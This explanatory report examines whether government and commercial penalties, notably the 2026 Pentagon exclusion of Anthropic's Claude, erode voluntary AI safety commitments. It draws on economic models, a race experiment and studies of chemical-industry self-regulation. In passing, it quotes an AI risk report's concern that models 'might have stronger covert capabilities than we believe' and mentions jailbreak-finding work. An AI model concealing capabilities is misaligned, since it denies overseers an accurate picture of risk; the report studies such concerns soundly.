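# Do penalties for safety-motivated restrictions erode voluntary AI safety commitments?

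## What labs promise and how they can be penalized for it

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or AI labs, have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, hold back models whose dangers they cannot control, forbid customers certain uses, and publish what they learn. A promise is a voluntary commitment if no law required it when the company made it. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI, from the rules on sentencing software in American courts to the labs' own promises. Rost called voluntary commitments "the actually operative governance mechanism for the most capable AI systems" but judged their institutional design the weakest of the six.

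A lab that keeps a safety promise may lose a contract or fall behind a competitor that promised nothing. In this report, a penalty is any loss a lab suffers because it restricted itself or disclosed a risk, whoever imposes it. The question is whether penalties lead labs to promise less and disclose less, and whether penalizing one lab also changes what the others do.

A dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made that question pressing in 2026. Anthropic refused a contract term allowing any lawful use of Claude, because it wanted to keep its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", and in March the department excluded Claude from its systems as a supply chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A federal judge in California found "unlawful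 retaliation" in August, as reported by Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion under a different rule, and Anthropic has asked that court to rehear the case, as Morse (2026) recounts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

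### Where the commitments came from

In July 2023 the Biden administration brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists their promises to test systems before release, partly through independent experts, to protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and to report publicly on each system's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. In the same document, the administration said it was drafting an executive order and would pursue legislation. The companies therefore made their promises under a regulatory threat, meaning the prospect that lawmakers will impose rules if firms do not restrain themselves.

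Sixteen organizations from the United States, China, Europe, the Middle East and elsewhere went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each signatory to publish a safety framework that explains which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each signatory also agreed to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. In the extreme, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. They could change their approaches if they explained the changes publicly, and they could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The UK government had added more organizations to the list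 by February 2025.

Safety frameworks then became common. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions, including California and the European Union, had begun to write some of the practices into law. The newest promises date from September 29, 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", a description that also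 fits voluntary commitments in general.

### Three kinds of commitment

Labs set out limits on development and release in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research center GovAI, the company committed in the original 2023 version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

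A lab can also restrain itself more than its framework requires. In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, whether or not the policy requires it. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a halt to the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company also delayed pre-training its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The frameworks don't show this kind of restraint, so someone who reads only them would also not notice if it ended.

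Usage restrictions are contract terms that forbid customers certain uses of a model. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which took effect on November 12, gathered the company's scattered rules against deceptive campaigns into one section. Anthropic had caught both government propagandists and private companies using Claude to run fake accounts and sham news sites. The update also drew on cases of misuse in weapons development and surveillance. Because usage restrictions bind the customer, unlike safety frameworks, which bind the lab, they are the most likely to provoke a dispute with a powerful customer.

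Labs also promise to test their models and publish the results. Anthropic has committed to publishing regular reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models, and it released its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, with redactions. Much of the report is a structured argument that its models are unlikely to have severe misalignment, a tendency to pursue goals their developers did not intend. One of the limitations it lists is headed "Models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe". A candid report will contain sentences like this that an opponent can quote.

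### Who imposes the penalty

Governments can penalize a lab as regulators, by opening investigations or withholding approvals, or as buyers, by choosing another supplier. Penalizing a lab as a buyer is easier, because an agency can avoid a supplier that insists on a restriction even if no law prohibits that restriction. A penalty is retaliation when a government, customer or trading partner deliberately imposes a loss in response to a restriction or to statements about it. The two courts considered, under different rules, whether the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic was retaliation, and the company won in one and lost in the other.

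Customers and business partners also penalize labs. A customer who wants a use that one lab forbids can buy from another, and a partner may drop a lab to protect its own standing with the government. The Pentagon's measure works partly in this way, because it bars the use of Claude in Defense Department work and so applies to contractors as well as the department itself (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

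Restraint does not always hurt a lab commercially. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but also that responsible practices attract staff. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then "become much more interested" in it. This is a chief executive's favorable account of his own company. However, Nolan (2026) also reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the November pause. A share price can rise for several reasons, but this is some evidence against the assumption that investors always treat a pause as a loss.

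A lab that restricts itself can lose sales or staff to rivals that do not, or develop its models more slowly than they do. This competitive disadvantage can penalize a lab even if nobody intends it to, and it was Anthropic's main stated reason for rewriting its framework in February 2026. According to GovAI's summary of the company's argument, catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and a lab that slows down alone falls behind without making the world much safer.

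Courts can penalize disclosure. A plaintiff who claims that a model caused harm will want to show that the developer knew of the danger and released the model anyway, and can look for evidence in the developer's published test results. The law can also encourage disclosure. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus for its sale of shares, which Basu quotes from a Reuters report. A company selling shares in the United States has good reason to include such a warning, because investors can sue it for omitting a material risk. But the warning might later help a plaintiff who sues the company over harm caused by its model.

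### How commitments erode

Voluntary commitments can weaken when a lab withdraws them, makes their wording vaguer, or stops talking about them, or when other labs decline to make them. Each form of erosion leaves different evidence.

The evidence that a lab has withdrawn a promise is that the promise appears in an earlier dated text but not in a later one. Anthropic makes this comparison fairly easy by posting old versions of its framework, many with the changes marked. However, a deletion does not prove a retreat. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of former safety goals, includes a plan to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that would match the combined efforts of everyone in its public bounty program. The company removed this goal from its list on October 19, 2026, because it had met it two weeks earlier, so anyone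 simply counting deleted promises would mistake the removal for erosion.

Wording becomes vaguer when a company replaces a condition that outsiders can check with one that depends on its own judgment. For example, "We will pause if the model passes this test" might become "we will consider whether a pause is appropriate". A useful test of any new text is whether an outsider could use it to tell if the company had broken its word. The Seoul signatories accepted roughly this standard for their thresholds: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Revisions can also make wording more precise. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research meant a doubling in the pace of overall AI progress, not in the productivity of researchers.

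Silence is harder to document because the evidence is an absence. It is easiest to notice when a lab breaks a schedule or habit, such as when a report does not appear when due, redactions increase from one edition to the next, or an executive stops mentioning a danger that used to come up in every speech. Tests that a lab decides not to run may leave no public trace. Employees would know about them, and so might embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access to a lab. Anthropic has begun to host such evaluators.

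The last form of erosion is a chilling effect, in which a firm gives up a restriction because it saw another firm punished and fears the same treatment. Convincing evidence would be a lab's internal records showing that it accepted contract terms it had earlier refused, or dropped a pledge it had been preparing, because of the other firm's punishment. The number of signatories to a commitment is much weaker evidence. Sixteen organizations signed in Seoul and six signed the 2026 accord, but different governments convened different groups to sign different texts. Anthropic has told the appeals court that the court's ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. This is a litigant's prediction about other firms, and only their later conduct can confirm it.

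### The causal problem

Even clear evidence of erosion does not show that a penalty caused it. According to Bot Mutiny, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the government's contract term. Anthropic's rewritten framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on the day of the meeting. Someone who knew only these two facts could easily conclude that the Pentagon had frightened the company into loosening its safety policy.

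Competition explains the rewrite better than the ultimatum does. At least one of the safety goals accompanying the new framework is dated February 19, five days before the meeting. The dispute was also over what a customer could do with Claude, which is a matter for contracts and usage restrictions, while the framework deals with catastrophic risk. And *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Government pressure may still have played a part, since Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" language into AI contracts in January and a company's stated reason need not be its only one.

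Measuring a penalty's effect requires estimating what would have happened without it. Commitments can also weaken because rivals are gaining, the regulatory threat has faded, or a new law has made a promise redundant. Sometimes the original promise was awkward to keep. In October 2024, well before the dispute, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its model evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late and concluding that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

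Comparing types of restrictions and labs can help separate the effects of retaliation from those of competitive pressure. If retaliation is weakening commitments, restrictions on military and surveillance uses should weaken more than limits on releasing models that could help make biological weapons, and labs that depend on government contracts should loosen their restrictions before labs that do not. Competitive pressure should weaken commitments more broadly, and its effects should have been visible before March 2026.

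Anthropic's later conduct does not show that penalties are harmless, either. Since its exclusion, the company has updated its usage restrictions, admitted embedded evaluators and paused a release, but it might have done more if nobody had punished it. Anthropic is also unlikely to be typical, because it turned down an ultimatum from its own country's military. Firms that saw the penalty but did not incur it are a better test. However, Rost warns that six cases "support pattern identification, not causal inference", and there are not many more frontier labs than that. Industries such as chemicals and pharmaceuticals have many more firms and decades of records, so comparisons are easier, although what those firms promised, and to whom, was often quite different.

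## When a voluntary safety commitment pays

Economists usually treat a voluntary commitment as an investment, in which a firm gives something up and expects to get more back. On that view a firm commits if

B + T > C + qR

B is the gain in reputation, including the staff and customers that the promise attracts. T is what the firm expects to save because its promise makes regulation less likely or milder. C is the cost of the restriction, including sales and time lost to rivals. In the last term, q is the probability of retaliation and R is the loss it would cause.

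Suppose that B is 30, T is 20 and C is 40. If nobody retaliates, the firm comes out 10 ahead. If there is a 20% chance of retaliation that would cost the firm 100, the expected loss from retaliation is 20, and the commitment leaves the firm 10 behind. The firm breaks even when q, the chance of retaliation, is 10%, so it would drop the commitment while still thinking that retaliation was very unlikely. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any actual lab.

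The formula assumes that a firm cares only about its average financial result. A lab whose leaders value safety for its own sake may commit at a loss, while a lab that could not survive R may refuse even a small risk of it. Breaking a promise can also damage a lab's reputation more than never making one. Penalties may therefore discourage new promises more than they lead labs to break old ones.

### What rivals add to the cost

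C depends heavily on what other firms do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule limiting the computing power they use for research would stretch this to 69 months. If only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals also slow down, but not as much, and risk falls by less than it would under the rule. Gan took the main inputs from a hypothetical scenario, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size.

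Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in a similar position. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs. Each participant played a company in a technology race and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid 1.4 units more that round, whatever the opponent did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, and whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 units, worth £2. The winner then risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

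On average, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that the 90% group would play more safely than the 60% group, but it did not. They added the 10% group later. The payoffs may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, one Unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize, and that round carries only a 10% risk of a setback even in the 90% group.

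The opponent's last move was a better guide to what players did. In a regression that controlled for race position, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind leaned toward Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis included each player's opening move. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that all of these findings are associations from exploratory analyses.

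The experiment is evidence about C, the cost of falling behind rivals, but not about retaliation. Players fell behind by choosing Safe, but nobody fined them for it. A test of retaliation would need a third player who could fine players for choosing Safe, and other pairs who saw the fine before choosing.

Language models are a poor substitute for human players in this game. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran seven models through versions of it with two to five players. They found that a model could recall the rules and still lose track of the state of the race, and that relabeling the possible responses could change its choices even though the game was the same.

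Han had earlier helped develop a mathematical model of a quite different penalty. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), developers choose whether to pledge to act safely, and their peers or an institution punish those who break the pledge. This arrangement led to socially beneficial outcomes in all the short-race scenarios considered, whereas punishing every risky choice could do harm. Such sanctions discourage developers from breaking a pledge, while retaliation discourages them from keeping one. Gan points out that the 2026 White House accord sets no penalties.

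### When the government opposes the restriction

Economists have given the most attention to T, the saving from avoided regulation. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modeled a regulator that negotiates with a polluter while the legislature may impose a law if the talks fail. The polluter compares the cost of the agreement with the expected cost of the law. Segerson and Miceli showed that the regulator and a single firm can always find an agreement that benefits both, and that the firm generally cuts its pollution more when the law is more likely. With several firms, each is tempted to let the others satisfy the regulator, which makes an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some firms still have an incentive to take part.

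*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models a threat of regulation that comes from consumers. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to pay to organize and lobby for a stricter rule. Firms can prevent the lobbying by cutting just enough that consumers would gain too little from it to justify the expense. If organizing is so expensive that consumers would never do it, firms cut nothing.

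Maxwell and colleagues tested this on American releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation required it. States with more members of conservation groups per head, the researchers' measure of regulatory threat, had lower releases per dollar of industrial output. Because pollution might affect membership, they used the membership level predicted from a state's education, voting and other characteristics. But a state with many graduates and few Republican voters may also have more demanding customers and employees, so the lower releases could reflect B as well as T.

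Experiments on voters, activists and government officials provide more direct evidence that T exists. According to *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, relatively modest voluntary environmental programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. A lab that makes a promise alone can therefore expect a smaller T than one that makes it with its rivals.

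This reasoning assumes that the government would otherwise demand more restraint than firms want. Maxwell and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. In their model, regulation never forces a firm to pollute more, so T cannot fall below zero. But the Pentagon demanded less restraint when it insisted on "any lawful use" terms. T can then become negative, because a conspicuous restriction may prompt officials to write a rule against restrictions of that kind. In the example above, if T falls from 20 to zero, the gain of 10 becomes a loss of 10, even without retaliation. If T falls to minus 10, the loss is 20. Such a rule would affect every supplier, whereas R is the loss to a firm that the government singles out, so the two losses should be counted separately.

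A hostile government does not always reduce T to zero, however. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, showed that a less likely law can lead an industry to do either more or less voluntarily. Suppose, in the units of their model, that a law would require a pollution cut of 0.5, and that an environmental group would have to spend 0.02 to campaign for it. Their formulas then give the following results:

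| Chance that the law passes if the group campaigns | Voluntary cut needed to prevent the campaign | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | Makes the cut, because it is cheap |
| 50% | 0.46 | Cuts nothing and takes its chances |
| 95% | 0.48 | Makes the cut, because the law is almost certain otherwise |

Lyon and Maxwell also found that an industry may restrain itself more, as insurance, when it does not know how costly a campaign would be for its opponents. They offered this as an explanation for why American companies were reducing greenhouse gas emissions in 2004 even though the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits.

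AI labs have similar reasons to look beyond the current administration, because other governments are already legislating and a later Congress may want to. A single government can also favor some restrictions and oppose others, as the White House accord and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic show. T may well be positive for a promise to test models and negative for a usage restriction, even for the same lab in the same year.

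### How an onlooker firm responds

An onlooker firm, which sees another firm punished but is not punished itself, has to estimate q from how the government treats others. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the government is tolerant and punishes 2% of firms that restrict themselves, and a 10% chance that the government is vindictive and punishes 50% of them. Its estimate of q is the weighted average, 6.8%. If the other numbers are the same as in the original example, the commitment is still worth making because its expected gain is about 3.

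Then the government punishes another firm. A vindictive government is far more likely to do this than a tolerant one, so the onlooker should raise its estimate of the chance that the government is vindictive to 74% (0.05 divided by 0.068, by Bayes' rule). Its estimate of q rises to 37%, and its expected gain of 3 becomes an expected loss of 27. A second punishment would raise q only to 49%. If onlookers reason this way, most of any chilling effect should follow the first prominent case.

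A court victory can reverse much of the change. If a ruling made a vindictive government reluctant to try again, so that it punished 10% of firms instead of 50%, q would fall to about 8% and the commitment would barely pay again. Onlookers cannot draw such a clear conclusion from the split rulings on Anthropic's exclusion. Even a complete victory might come too late to recover the lost business, in which case q would fall but R would remain high.

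If the punished firm gains sales, onlookers should also become more willing to commit. Higher sales do not change the chance of retaliation, but they suggest that B is larger or R is smaller than onlookers thought. The gain would have to be large to make up for the change in q. At a q of 37%, B would have to rise from 30 to more than 57 before the commitment paid. The punished firm's lost contracts also become available to its competitors, so an onlooker that keeps the same restriction gives up more revenue than before.

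How much another lab should learn from a penalty also depends on how similar its position is to the punished firm's. A lab that tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons learns little about its own risk of being penalized from a dispute over surveillance. It learns more if it sells to the same agency under similar terms.

It also matters whether the government objects to the restriction or to the publicity. A lab can decline to release a model without announcing the decision, and officials are unlikely to punish a decision they do not know about. A usage restriction is harder to hide, because the customer reads the contract. But a customer may tolerate a limit in private that it would feel obliged to fight once newspapers reported it, so q can be much higher if the restriction is publicized.

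A firm cannot earn much reputation or forestall much regulation with a restriction that nobody knows about. Suppose that a restriction costs only 12, that publicizing it brings the usual 50 in B and T, and that keeping it private brings 15, mostly from employees who know about it. If publicity carries a 40% chance of losing 100, the firm can expect to lose 2 by publicizing the restriction and gain 3 by keeping it private, so it would keep the restriction and stop talking about it. If the restriction cost the original 40, the firm would lose 25 even by keeping it private, so it would abandon it. Retaliation against publicity may therefore lead firms to stop talking about their cheap restrictions and to abandon the expensive ones.

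### The case that penalties improve promises

The economist Michael Spence's theory of signaling, from the 1970s, supports the opposite prediction. In his best-known example, employers can infer from a degree that a worker is able, even if the worker learned nothing useful, provided that less able workers would find a degree too difficult or expensive to be worth getting. Similarly, outsiders learn little about a lab from a promise that requires no sacrifice, because a lab that did not care about safety would make it too. A lab that keeps its promise after losing a contract over it has shown that it values the restriction more than the contract.

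Penalties might then drive out insincere promises and raise the value of the rest. Suppose half of all firms are sincere, meaning that keeping the restriction is worth 25 to them in addition to any commercial benefit. Outsiders cannot tell which firms are sincere, so they reward every firm that promises according to the share of those firms that are sincere. B is 60 if all of them are sincere and 30 if half are. T is 20 and C is 40, as before.

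| Expected penalty (qR) | Insincere firms that promise | B | Net gain to a sincere firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 30 | 35 |
| 20 | Half | 40 | 25 |
| 50 | None | 60 | 15 |
| 70 | None | – | Negative, so sincere firms stop too |

At an expected penalty of 20, some insincere firms stay, because a promise becomes more valuable when others leave. At 50, they have all left, and anyone who hears a promise can believe it. This could benefit the public even though firms make fewer promises. The experiments on voters and officials suggest that modest voluntary programs reduce the demand for strict rules. If so, removing insincere promises might make laws that bind every firm more likely.

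However, the penalty leaves sincere firms worse off in every row, despite their better reputation, and a large enough penalty stops them from making promises too. An insincere firm can also promise, benefit from the better reputation, and withdraw when someone threatens to retaliate. Outsiders therefore learn much more from who keeps a promise under threat than from who makes one. Even then, they may mistake wealth for sincerity, because a sincere lab that depends on government contracts may give in, while a less committed lab with few such contracts holds out at little cost.

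Both accounts predict that firms will make fewer promises after a penalty, so counting promises cannot decide between them. The signaling account predicts that labs will mostly drop promises they were already failing to keep, and that the remaining promises will attract more staff and customers than before. If penalties simply erode commitments, labs will also drop promises they had been keeping at real expense, and outsiders will not reward the remaining ones any more than before. The best test would compare labs with similar amounts of government business. If the labs that keep their commitments after a penalty are those with the best record of keeping promises, penalties are separating sincere labs from insincere ones. If labs drop their commitments at the same rate regardless of their record, penalties are weakening commitments without making the remaining ones more credible.

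## How voluntary programs decay without any penalty

A voluntary commitment can fail even if nobody punishes the firms that keep it. This ordinary decay is the baseline for judging what penalties add. The best evidence of it comes from American factories, which since 1987 have had to report their toxic chemical releases to a public database, the Toxic Release Inventory. Researchers can therefore compare what companies promised with what their plants emitted.

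### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt every chemical company, because most Americans did not distinguish one from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public who viewed the industry favorably fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, responded with Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices covering pollution, plant safety, transport and relations with neighbors.

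The codes required companies to have certain procedures but left the results up to them. The pollution code demanded "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association said it would expel persistent offenders but never did, partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

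According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, the association tightened the program slowly. At first there was no deadline, and only a hired consultant knew how individual members were doing. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place, and began sharing the names of laggards with a committee of their peers. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and share the ranking with them. The written rules therefore got stricter throughout the 1990s rather than eroding.

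### What the members' plants emitted

King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted emissions of each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and the kind of chemicals it made. They counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted.

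Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the program began, and they then improved more slowly. The difference in yearly improvement was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation, and was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics. That test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the program did harm, and more confident that it had not helped.

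King and Lenox also looked at whether progress sped up after 1989. The average yearly cut in emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among nonmember firms but by only about 2 among members. When plants were compared instead of firms, members did somewhat better but still sped up less than nonmembers. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions even though nonmembers were cutting emissions faster. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the firms that had not joined. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

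A comparison like this can mislead if the firms that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey makes Dow more likely to join, Dow's Louisiana plant is more likely to become a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. The Louisiana plant's later emissions are then better evidence of what membership does. The method assumes that the New Jersey plant does not pass on cleaner technology to the Louisiana plant. If it did, the program would tend to look more effective than it was.

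In their working paper, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that members' plants emitted 3% to 5% more toxic air pollution per employee than comparable plants. The difference could have been due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the higher estimate ran from 2% less pollution to 12% more. In 2013, with a sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this equaled losing roughly four years of progress. The size of the increase depends on the sample and the measure, but neither version is consistent with a substantial reduction.

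### Adverse selection and free-riding

Economists have two explanations for results like these. One is adverse selection, in which a program attracts the firms with the most to hide because they have the most to gain from a good reputation. The other is free-riding, in which members benefit from the program's reputation without doing what it requires. Both depend on outsiders being unable to tell good members from bad ones.

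Members were dirtier than nonmembers, but this is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it looks, because most members had not chosen Responsible Care. They already belonged to the trade association when it made the program compulsory. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data, 89% of the observations of members' plants came from firms that had belonged in 1988 and 1989. The firms that joined later were also dirtier than those that stayed out, but King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations.

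Free-riding explains more, because members shared the program's benefits whether or not they contributed. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up Responsible Care. King adds in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an essay published by the Tuck School of Business, that the program raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern. A member that did not cut its emissions would still have gained from this, receiving B without incurring C in the previous section's formula.

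Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership had a worse effect on plants that had been polluting less. These plants had the most room to relax their efforts, while the dirtiest plants may have been learning from other members or coming under pressure from them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that the program significantly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1% of participating plants.

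Some members did take the program seriously. Nash summarizes interviews at 16 medium-sized firms, which included "drifters" that only documented what they already did and "leaders" that committed significant resources and senior managers' time. All 16 had become stricter with the companies that transported and distributed their chemicals. A rule is easier to adopt when another firm has to do most of the work. AI labs may likewise find it easier to restrict their customers than themselves, at least when the customer is not powerful enough to retaliate.

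### Accidents, and what certification changed

The program has a better record on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69%, or about 3 a year for every 100 plants. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% if the underlying accident rate was the same. Even the smaller reduction would avoid $180 million in losses a year.

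The gap between these estimates is a reason not to rely on either number, but both methods found a benefit. Responsible Care began as a response to Bhopal, so plant managers may have given its safety codes priority. Companies also have a selfish reason to prevent accidents. An explosion destroys their own equipment and makes the news, while slightly higher emissions cost them little and are visible only to someone who looks them up. Voluntary programs may therefore work best when they help firms do something already in their interest.

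After King and Lenox published their results, the association overhauled the program. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association's vice president, Terry Yosie, said that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes and that a new security program required third-party verification. From 2005, all members had to obtain certification from outside auditors. In his essay, King credits the industry with responding constructively and reports early evidence that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced their production of toxic chemicals.

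Later research was less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with nonmembers before and after certification became compulsory. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. These results don't rule out a modest benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare. But if certification were what the programs had lacked, two studies of this size should have had a good chance of detecting its effect.

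One possible reason is that auditors checked procedures instead of results. Under the optional verification scheme the association introduced in 1994, a team would check that a company had a documented plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. If the later certifiers also focused on procedures, a plant could pass without reducing its emissions. An outside audit of an AI lab could have the same weakness if it confirmed that the lab had a testing process but not that the tests could detect a dangerous capability.

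A second possibility is that certification did not attach serious enough consequences to failure. King's essay lists impartial evaluation as a condition for effective self-regulation, but puts a direct way of sanctioning offenders first. An auditor can reveal that a member has fallen short, but somebody still has to act on the finding.

### The government's 33/50 program

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a voluntary program from 1991 to 1995 to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from their 1988 level, by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The agency invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 agreed to take part. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* that companies faced no penalty for refusing to join or for dropping out later. Participants did not have to set numerical targets, although most did.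 In return for joining, they received certificates and a mention in the agency's reports.

The EPA announced that it had met the 50% goal a year early. Between 1990 and 1996, participants cut their releases by 59% and other reporting firms cut theirs by 43%. But releases had been falling since before the program began, and the companies that joined may have been planning larger cuts anyway. Economists have reached very different conclusions about how much credit the program deserves:

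| Study | Firms | Estimated effect on participants' releases |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon (1999) | Chemical companies, 1991–93 | A significant reduction of less than 19% |
| Vidovic and Khanna (2007) | Manufacturers in 19 industry groups, 1991–95 | None; releases were already on a downward trend |
| Innes and Sam (2008) | 319 manufacturers, 1989–95 | A reduction of more than 45%, mostly in the first year |

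Studies of the program disagree partly because they treat the general trend in pollution differently. Khanna and Damon, in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, corrected for firms choosing whether to join. But according to Innes and Sam, in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Khanna and Damon did not account for time effects, meaning changes that affected all firms in a given year, such as new regulations or cheaper substitutes for a solvent. Without that adjustment, researchers can credit the program with reductions that were happening across all firms. Vidovic and Khanna, in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, attributed the whole decline to a trend independent of the program.

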